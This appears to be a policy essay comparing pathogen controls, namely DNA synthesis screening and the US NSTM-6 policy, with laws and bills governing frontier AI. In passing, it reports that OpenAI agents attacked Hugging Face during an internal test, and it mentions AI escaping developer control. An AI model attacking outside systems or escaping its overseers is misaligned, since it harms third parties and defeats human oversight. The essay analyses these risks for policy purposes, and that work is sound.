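| Policies of 2024 and 2026 | COVID-19 pandemic | Federally funded scientists and institutions |

Binding rules have only sometimes come before the first grave harm. Japan's army spread plague among Chinese civilians three decades before the Biological Weapons Convention, though the convention did come before anyone could engineer a virus. The first rules on gain-of-function research were a response to published papers rather than deaths, which makes them one of the better examples of acting early. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, however, those rules failed when they were most needed.

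American criminal law and the select agent rules apply regardless of who funds the work, but the restrictions on gain-of-function research are tied to federal grants. The 2026 policy goes a little further by requiring institutions that take federal money to report dangerous projects that someone else funds. The restrictions still leave a gap for privately funded laboratories, and the ban would not have stopped the horsepox synthesis in Canada, which a company paid for.

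The updating test gives the most uneven results. The convention's wording has lasted more than 50 years, but its members have failed for 25 years to agree on how to verify compliance. Officials have repeatedly rewritten the gain-of-function rules, but by the summer of 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began, no permanent replacement for the 2017 framework was in operation. Wain-Hobson points out that most of the seven outcomes in the new ban had already appeared in a 2004 report, so the delay came from officials' failure to settle what to do about experiments they already knew were worrying, not from fast-moving science.

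Few other governments oversee dual-use research. The Global Health Security Index found in 2019 that fewer than 5% of the 195 countries it compared provided any oversight. Canada is an exception, with a law that requires laboratories handling human pathogens to be licensed, whoever funds them. But that law was already in force when the Alberta group made horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier.

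## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Licensing laboratories does not cover the companies that sell them DNA. Under synthesis screening, these suppliers examine each order for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customer who placed it, before making the material. Biologists all over the world use synthetic DNA, but most buy it from a much smaller number of companies, so one rule for suppliers can reach most users. Companies, scientists and officials have broadly agreed for well over a decade that suppliers should screen, so the history of screening shows how long a binding rule can take even when there is little organised opposition.

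### How a supplier checks an order

The customer sends the supplier a sequence of letters, which stand for the four nucleotides that make up DNA. Software compares the order with databases of known genes and looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It checks the order in short sections, called windows, to find a dangerous stretch inside a long harmless one. Shorter windows can detect smaller fragments but produce more accidental matches.

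Deciding what counts as a match takes judgement, because dangerous bacteria share many genes with harmless relatives. The first federal guidance, in 2010, recommended a "Best Match" test, which flagged an order if the most similar known sequence came from a listed pathogen. The suppliers' own consortium instead had a person read the whole list of similar sequences, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. This used more evidence than the federal test's single comparison, but the result depended on the reader's skill rather than a clear criterion.

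A flag on a DNA order is weak evidence that the customer is dangerous. Suppose a supplier receives a million orders a year, one of them from someone planning an attack, and its screening software flags 1% of the innocent orders. Even if the software flags the dangerous order, that order is one of about 10,000 flagged. Most of the others come from people with good reasons to study a pathogen, such as vaccine researchers. The supplier's staff therefore have to verify the customer's identity and check that they have a legitimate use for the sequence. If the staff aren't satisfied, they should refuse the order and report it to the authorities.

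A federal framework issued in 2024 required suppliers to perform these checks, keep records of orders, protect their computer systems, and attest that they followed the framework (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Records matter because a supplier cannot see what its customers buy from competitors. If something gets past the first check, investigators can use several companies' records to trace it to its source.

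### From poliovirus to the first guidance

In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence, using pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Private organisations responded before the government did. By the middle of the decade they had written screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

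The press added some pressure in 2006, when the British newspaper *The Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier. The same year, a US federal advisory board recommended guidance on screening. In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to run voluntary checks, and that November the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft recommendations. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) records that the draft received 22 responses, which suggests that few people outside the field were paying attention.

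The final version of the guidance appeared in October 2010. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, it was the first national guidance of its kind. It asked suppliers to voluntarily check customers and compare orders with the select agent list and the American list of export-controlled organisms.

*Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued for voluntary guidelines for much the same reasons as Gary Marchant, but the record weakens that argument, because officials can neglect voluntary guidelines as easily as a statute. The consortium updated its standards in 2017, but the government left its voluntary guidance unrevised for 13 years, while the technology moved from whole genomes of known pathogens towards fragments that a laboratory could join together.

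HHS (2023) broadened its screening guidance in October 2023 to cover customers and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

### A funding condition, then a gap

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same month, made screening a condition of federal research funding. The White House published the details on 29 April 2024. Researchers with federal life sciences grants would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from companies that screened.

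The framework had two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to screen orders in windows of 200 nucleotides. From 13 October 2026, the window was to shrink to 50 nucleotides, and suppliers were also to look for harmful sequences from organisms not on any control list, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. But on 5 May 2025, President Trump's order on biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

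They missed the deadline by 15 months. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*, written during the delay, described a system that still relied on voluntary guidelines and had no clear requirement to screen orders. Trump's order said he wanted stronger screening, but he left the country with weaker rules for a year and a half.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
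| Scientists announce synthetic poliovirus | 2002 | |
| Suppliers form a screening consortium | 2009 | 7 years |
| First federal guidance, voluntary | October 2010 | 1 year |
| Revised guidance, voluntary | October 2023 | 13 years |
| Framework tied to research funding | April 2024 | 6 months |
| Framework suspended | May 2025 | 12 months |
| Open letter asks for a law | June 2026 | 13 months |
| National policy, NSTM-6 | November 2026 | 5 months |
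| NSTM-6 fully in force | October 2027 | 11 months |

The longest delay, between the two sets of guidance, is hard to blame on legislative procedure because officials needed no vote in Congress. The delay after May 2025 was shorter but arguably worse, because a detailed rule already existed. Under the old timetable, 50-nucleotide screening would have begun about a year before the new policy comes fully into force.

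### What the science did meanwhile

The Stony Brook group copied an existing genome. On 6 August 2026 *Science* published work by researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, who had used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that these were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and could lead to new treatments. The work does not show that AI can design a virus that infects people. But biologists had gone from copying a viral genome to designing new ones before the United States had a screening rule fully in force.

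An October 2025 study in *Science* found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past suppliers' screening software in computer tests. Screening companies issued fixes before the paper appeared, moving much faster than the government had. But each supplier still has to install such updates, and future ones will need funding.

There will probably be many more rounds. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, list recent advances in DNA assembly and AI that had already forced them to change their strategy. They remain optimistic about better screening software, but even after years of promoting screening, they would give it a lower priority if it became much less reliable.

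### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. It takes effect in stages over 340 days. The fullest public account of its terms is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which favours a broader law.

Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grant holder, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

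To qualify, a supplier must have a verified screener check every order of 50 nucleotides or more. It must also vet its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve.

Benchtop machines need a different rule, because no supplier sees what DNA a laboratory makes on its own equipment. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of these machines. NSTM-6 requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use under approved conditions. This requirement is close to the milder reading of the Wingspread statement.

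The rule applies only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, worries about the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require it.

### NIST and the penalties

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency for measurement and technical standards, will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their screening. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers chose their own software and largely certified their own compliance. Independent testing is probably the biggest improvement in the new policy, because customers cannot tell a good screener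 from a bad one.

Central testing also suits a threat that changes quickly. NIST can change the list or the tests without asking Congress or rewriting the policy, which the White House must review at least every four years. But suppliers cannot qualify until NIST has verified the screeners they use, so a shortage of staff there could delay the whole scheme. NIST's duties are also "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

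A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. The False Claims Act also applies, as it does under the July 2026 policy on risky research. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchases centrally. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects university biosafety officers to have a heavy workload. He also thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a gap.

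### Buyers without federal money

The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. An estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Trump's order was meant to extend screening to this work, but NSTM-6 says only that officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders".

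Some private buyers will also face the new checks, because many suppliers serve both private and federally funded customers. Suppose a company earns $2 million a year in profit, 40% of it from federally funded customers, and certification costs $300,000. Without certification it would lose $800,000, so it pays for the checks and may find it easier to run them on every order. A rival that sells only to private customers loses nothing by skipping certification, and it can use the $300,000 it saves to undercut the first company. The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible suppliers have had to compete with those that skip safeguards.

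Even a few such rivals would give an attacker a place to buy dangerous sequences. To address this, Sentinel Bio's staff want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030 and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy that a malicious buyer cannot tell which suppliers might let an order through. If 80% of suppliers screened and caught 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of setting off an alarm with the first order. An attacker who knew which companies did not screen could order from one of them with almost no risk of detection.

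That secrecy conflicts somewhat with certification, because grant holders need to know which suppliers qualify, and anyone else who sees the list can work out which ones are missing. A law covering every supplier would remove most of this problem within the United States.

### The pending bills

Both houses of Congress have bipartisan bills on screening, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The Senate bill appears to be the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the act would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, and would set up audits and adversarial tests. It also calls for a review of the government's biosecurity powers as a whole.

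| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | Cotton–Klobuchar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies through | Federal research grants | Federal research grants | The sale of DNA to American customers |
| Check on suppliers | Mostly their own statements | NIST verification and testing | Audits and adversarial tests |
| Can a president withdraw it alone? | Yes, and one did | Yes | No |

NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them. Its preferred law would cover suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and would apply to sales to any buyer, American or not. The Commerce Department would have to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test screeners. The two-year review is a sensible response to what happened after 2010 because a fixed date makes neglect easier to see, though it doesn't ensure that the revisions are good.

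A statute's main advantage is that it would last. In July 2025, two months after Trump suspended the old framework, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned of "policy whiplash between administrations". Suppliers have less reason to invest in screening if the next president may drop the requirement. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) also recommends that Congress include a process for updating the technical guidance, so that a new threat would not require a new law. The Montreal Protocol worked in much the same way.

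Neither bill had passed by mid-November 2026, when NTI set a target of early in the next Congress. That Congress begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### Screening abroad

An American law would not bind a foreign company that sells nothing to Americans. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the rest may screen without advertising it. Many are in poorer countries whose governments have not yet considered the subject, so the lack of rules there doesn't usually reflect opposition.

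The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening across the European Union, for private buyers as well as publicly funded ones. New Zealand also has an initiative, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). None of these governments has moved far ahead of the United States, but the Commission's proposal, if enacted, would reach further than NSTM-6.

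Mehta and Hopkins expect American buying power to do more than diplomacy. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to American universities will have to meet American standards, and may then apply them to all its customers. This could work well for large exporters, but it will do little about small companies with only local customers, for which the cost of screening is an obstacle. Free software helps reduce that cost. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* presents one such tool, the Common Mechanism, which its developers designed partly for this purpose, though a supplier still needs staff who can investigate flagged orders.

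### Who supplied the pressure

In June 2026 an open letter asked Congress to make screening and record keeping mandatory. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, executives of DNA companies such as Twist Bioscience, former security officials, and Nobel laureates. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise the letter and reproduces it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). It was signed both by Mustafa Suleyman, who wants to contain AI and synthetic biology, and by Sayash Kapoor, who would rather restrict an attacker's materials than AI models.

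The letter gave AI as its reason for urgency. It said that AI systems now outperform expert virologists on questions about technical laboratory procedures. But it also called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and argued that screening was worthwhile whatever one's view of AI.

No popular movement pushed for DNA screening, and nothing like the Baby Tooth Survey gave families a personal reason to care about it. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the theory that checks appear only under public pressure, because the people with the most to lose from a rule were among those asking for it. The large suppliers already pay for screening, so a law would mainly raise the costs of competitors that do not. The AI companies would pay almost nothing, and they may hope that a strong check on DNA will weaken the case for limits on their own products. Neither motive makes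 the proposal a bad one, but Congress should watch for rules that suit established suppliers better than new ones. Mehta and Hopkins list such capture among the main risks.

It is also unclear how much the letter achieved. NSTM-6 came five months later, but the White House had owed a replacement since August 2025, and it issued another funding condition instead of the general duty the signatories wanted. They had asked Congress to act before the session ended. Companies, scientists and security officials could supply a tested proposal and remove most of the opposition to it, but they could not make members of Congress afraid of doing nothing. Kefauver's drug bill, which also faced opposition from a powerful industry, stalled in much the same way until the thalidomide scandal.

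## Controls on advanced AI compared with those on pathogens

The AI executives who signed the June letter wanted Congress to regulate DNA suppliers. Congress has not passed a safety law for their own most capable models either. AI now has some controls comparable to those on dangerous pathogens, though people who want such a law often say it has almost none, which was close to the truth in 2022. By December 2026, the European Union and California could both fine a developer for concealing a serious incident, and New York was about to join them. AI still lacks the controls that a biosafety officer would think of first, such as background checks on the people who handle the dangerous material and regular inspections.

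### Laws already in force

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe must document it and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test the models by trying to make them misbehave, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents.

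These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules until December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The delay does not change the duties of frontier developers, which depend on the model rather than on how a customer uses it.

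California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model they release. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about ten minutes of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

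New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Developers have had to register with the state since November. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, listed SB 315 with the Californian and New York laws among those her original federal bill would have taken over.

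*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among American states and foreign governments that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. This demand is fairly light, since the companies write the frameworks themselves. California's SB 53 does not let the state stop a model's release. Much will depend on how officials carry out the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects their choices to affect AI regulation well beyond California.

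China's rules apply earlier in a product's life than the American ones. A company must assess the security of a generative AI service and register it with the authorities before the public can use it. This assessment includes the refusal tests that Hadfield and Clark describe. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. But these rules mostly concern what a public service produces, so they largely don't cover a model that a Chinese company uses only in its own laboratory, even if the model is dangerous.

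### The White House accord

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord with President Trump that differs in kind from these laws. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about having internal and external auditors assess safety.

Trump then set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are also to announce by then how they will keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" for an independent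 committee of each board to review compliance by that date.

No statute enforces the 31 December date that some reports call a deadline. A company that missed it would have broken a promise, and the most obvious legal risk would be a consumer protection case for deception. Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor but not to complete a serious audit. The accord does not publicly specify what the auditors may see or whom they must tell if they find something alarming. The companies also choose their own auditors, whereas a laboratory that works with anthrax does not choose its inspectors.

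### Who reviews a model before release

In January 2024 the United States began requiring some AI developers to give the Commerce Department their safety test results before releasing models, as Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) reported. President Biden ordered this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over companies for national defence. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

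The present system dates from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the process described in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a developer may submit a model to the government, and officials measure its hacking ability with a classified benchmark. If the model scores above a threshold, the developer gives the government up to 30 days with it before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and that an earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days.

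The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Its legal force comes from the president's authority over his agencies, so it tells officials what to offer and places no duty on developers.

In practice, developers may not feel free to refuse. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases. By October the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement de facto licensing.

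The anonymous accounts and the official denial can both be accurate, because a government can get companies to do what it wants without requiring formal approval if they fear what else it might do. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, worried that the June order could let officials punish companies that had quarrelled with the administration.

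The main weakness of the American review as a safety control is that, if the White House delays an AI model, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was dangerous or the company was out of favour. The Select Agent Program, by contrast, refuses people on grounds that Congress wrote into law, and it publishes how many it refuses and why.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, is also short of money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its evaluations. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that five leading developers have agreed to let the centre test their models, but that they can withdraw.

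### Four bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to put testing and the power to stop a model into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most comprehensive proposals, each of which would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act is a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.) Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act. Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and revised it in November without his formal support. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is narrower and followed the attack on Hugging Face.

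| Bill | Who tests models | Who can stop one | When duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Emergency powers almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Commerce regulator, which must approve each release | Once the licensing system exists |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations that Commerce licenses | Commerce Department | Main rules due in 180 days, in the July version |
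| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | Homeland Security Secretary | Rules due in 90 days |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four that would have the government test models itself. Its evaluators would examine a model both before the developer used it internally and before release. Testing before internal use would be a significant change, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release review would have begun. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research. But the quality of the tests would depend on the evaluators' skill, and Congress would have to give the centre far more than $10 million a year.

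The FRONTIER Act requires less of the government. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, under the July version licensed organisations decide whether a developer's safety framework is good enough, and a separate auditor certifies that the developer follows it. Commerce intervenes only when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised bill adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors.

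Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, doubts that outside organisations can replace government reviewers, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his bill, which would require developers to give the NSA each powerful model for 30 days, or 60 if it needs an extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. American drug law had a similar clause when Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, and Congress abolished it in 1962. Gottheimer's version would protect companies from a slow agency, but it would also let them release models before the review was finished if the agency had too few staff.

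Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year from other people's use. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose almost 15% of it in a year, so the threat is much more serious than California's.

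The Kill Switch Act might not apply to an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which inspired it. The Act covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Some proposals would make it harder for the government to stop a model. Anthropic's draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model. The judge could do so only if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or cause losses above $1 billion, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate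 negotiators discussed letting the government block a release and the company then challenge the decision in court. Those talks had stalled by the end of September.

Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from the kind of political pressure that worried Londoño. For an irreversible harm, though, the Senate's sequence is better, because a company can recover from a few weeks of lost sales but compensation cannot undo an epidemic. Prompt court review would still limit abuse of an emergency power.

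The bills and the industry have also diverged on state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. None of the three comprehensive proposals would now preempt stronger state laws, but Anthropic's draft would preempt some.

### AI and pathogens side by side

The table compares the rules in force in December 2026. The pathogen column describes American controls on select agents, except in the last two rows.

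| Control | Pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Required before anyone may possess a listed agent | EU: developers notify the Commission of the largest models. New York: large developers register. China: companies register public services. No US federal register |
| Personnel vetting | FBI records check for everyone with access | None required |
| Inspection | Regular; 196 visits in 2024 | EU: the Commission may evaluate models. US: voluntary tests |
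| Incident reporting | Immediate, for any theft, loss or release | EU: serious incidents. California: 15 days. New York: 72 hours from January 2027 |
| Export control | Licences for listed agents and equipment in Australia Group countries | US licences for advanced chips; none for model weights |
| Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention, 189 countries, no inspectors | None that bans any kind of AI system |

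AI rules come closest to biosecurity rules on incident reporting, but they define incidents differently. Select agent laboratories must report releases even when nobody falls ill. California's law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so an attack that damages only computers could go unreported unless it fits another part of the definition. Regulators learn a great deal from accidents that nearly hurt someone. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have counted any loss of control and any theft of model weights, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

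The controls in the pathogen column are weaker than they look. The select agent rules cover only listed agents and toxins, the treaty has no inspectors, and the American restrictions on gain-of-function research don't apply to laboratories without federal funding. AI law is stronger on this last point because the AI Act and the state laws were written for private companies and bind them regardless of who funds the work.

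AI is now subject to some controls comparable to those on pathogens, but there are still almost no comparable personnel rules, inspections or treaties. Under American federal law, almost all AI controls are voluntary except those on chips.

### Lessons from the Select Agent Program

An obvious response is to copy the missing controls from biology. *Catching Bugs*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines the Select Agent Program as a possible model for AI. It argues that in both fields governments have little expertise, the risks are uncertain and change quickly, and serious harm can happen during development as well as after release.

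IAPS considers the programme's timing a useful precedent. A laboratory must register before it gets the pathogen, rather than when it wants to sell a product. The equivalent for AI would be a licence to develop a frontier model. A company would have to register before it started a large training run, have its security inspected, and name the staff with access to the finished model. The MONITOR Act's licence would come later, since a developer needs it only for release.

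The paper also warns against regulating by checklist. An inspector with a checklist asks whether the laboratory has a lock, a logbook and a written procedure, while one who looks at risk asks what could go wrong there and whether the laboratory's precautions would prevent it. The Army laboratory in Utah that shipped live anthrax had a procedure for killing it first, but the procedure didn't work.

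The list of agents is a checklist too, and regulators took ten years to add the SARS virus to it. The computing thresholds in AI law can also become outdated. Suppose engineers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, below even the European threshold, but would be just as dangerous. The EU partly avoids this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it.

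A list has a more basic limitation for AI, because developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after other people have used it for months. Microbiologists, by contrast, know what anthrax does before they order any. A development licence would therefore have to be based on forecasts and periodic tests during training, and the regulator would need the power to stop a training run if the test results were worse than expected.

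Personnel vetting would be easier to transfer to AI. The select agent system clears fewer than 9,000 people, and a rule limited to those who can copy or alter a frontier model's weights might cover a similar number. Such checks would probably deter some spies and thieves, but they would miss people with clean records, such as Bruce Ivins, if he was guilty. They also would not stop software agents, such as the intruders in the Hugging Face attack.

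### Chips and DNA suppliers

Both fields have chokepoints, meaning steps that few suppliers control. In theory, AI's is easier to regulate because it involves fewer companies. More than 700 companies sell synthetic DNA, whereas Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips used to train AI and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of them. A rule for these two companies affects almost every frontier AI developer in the world.

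American chip policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including two companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

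Chinese developers could also get computing power by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Commerce did not issue a rule against this until 16 November 2026. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. A chokepoint makes a rule easier to enforce, but it also gives a single company, with far more influence than any DNA supplier, a strong financial incentive to lobby against the rule.

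Chip controls also do much less to restrict existing models than to restrict the training of new frontier models, which takes tens of thousands of chips. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, and someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over two hours. Eight H200 chips have enough memory to run it.

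Pathogens copy themselves too, and unlike a file they can spread without anyone's help. But a thief who steals a vial has to keep the contents alive and grow more for each buyer. Someone who steals weights can send perfect copies to a thousand people, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin says he thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, though he doesn't present this as a documented case. The United States has no licence requirement for exporting weights. The Biden administration issued one for the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration scrapped it that May, before companies had to comply.

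Some developers give their weights away, and no register could keep track of who has a model that anyone can download. Such weights are more like the published genome of a virus than a vial of smallpox. A genome is harmless until someone turns it into DNA, and suppliers can refuse to do that. The closest equivalent for AI would be to require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a limited version, which would have required these companies to report foreign customers who trained AI models. However, a DNA supplier can compare an order with known pathogens, while a cloud company sees how much computing a customer uses but usually not what it is for.

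### General purpose and private money

Very few people need anthrax, so a government can make everyone who wants it register. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models for ordinary work, nearly all of them harmlessly, so licensing every user would make no sense. Regulators can instead license the few companies that build the models, or restrict access to particular abilities, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Restricting access is difficult for the same reason as checking customers in DNA screening, because most people who ask a model about software flaws or viruses have a good reason.

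Removing a dangerous ability from a general-purpose model is also harder than removing a pathogen from a laboratory. A licensing officer can ask a scientist why the project needs plague bacteria and whether a safer strain would do. The developer of a coding model can't make a similar substitution, because repairing software and attacking it take the same skill.

Funding rules are the pathogen controls that transfer least well to AI. The July 2026 policy on risky research and the November policy on DNA orders both work through federal grants, which most academic biologists need. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers. The government can threaten to stop buying from them, as the Defense Department did with Anthropic, but that threat had more to do with a dispute between the two than with the safety of a model. Controls on AI developers therefore need a statute that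 applies regardless of how they are funded, which makes the select agent law a better template than the gain-of-function rules.

### Restricting pathogen data by risk

Some AI models learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text, and could eventually help someone design a more dangerous virus. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the data that such a model would need. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting.

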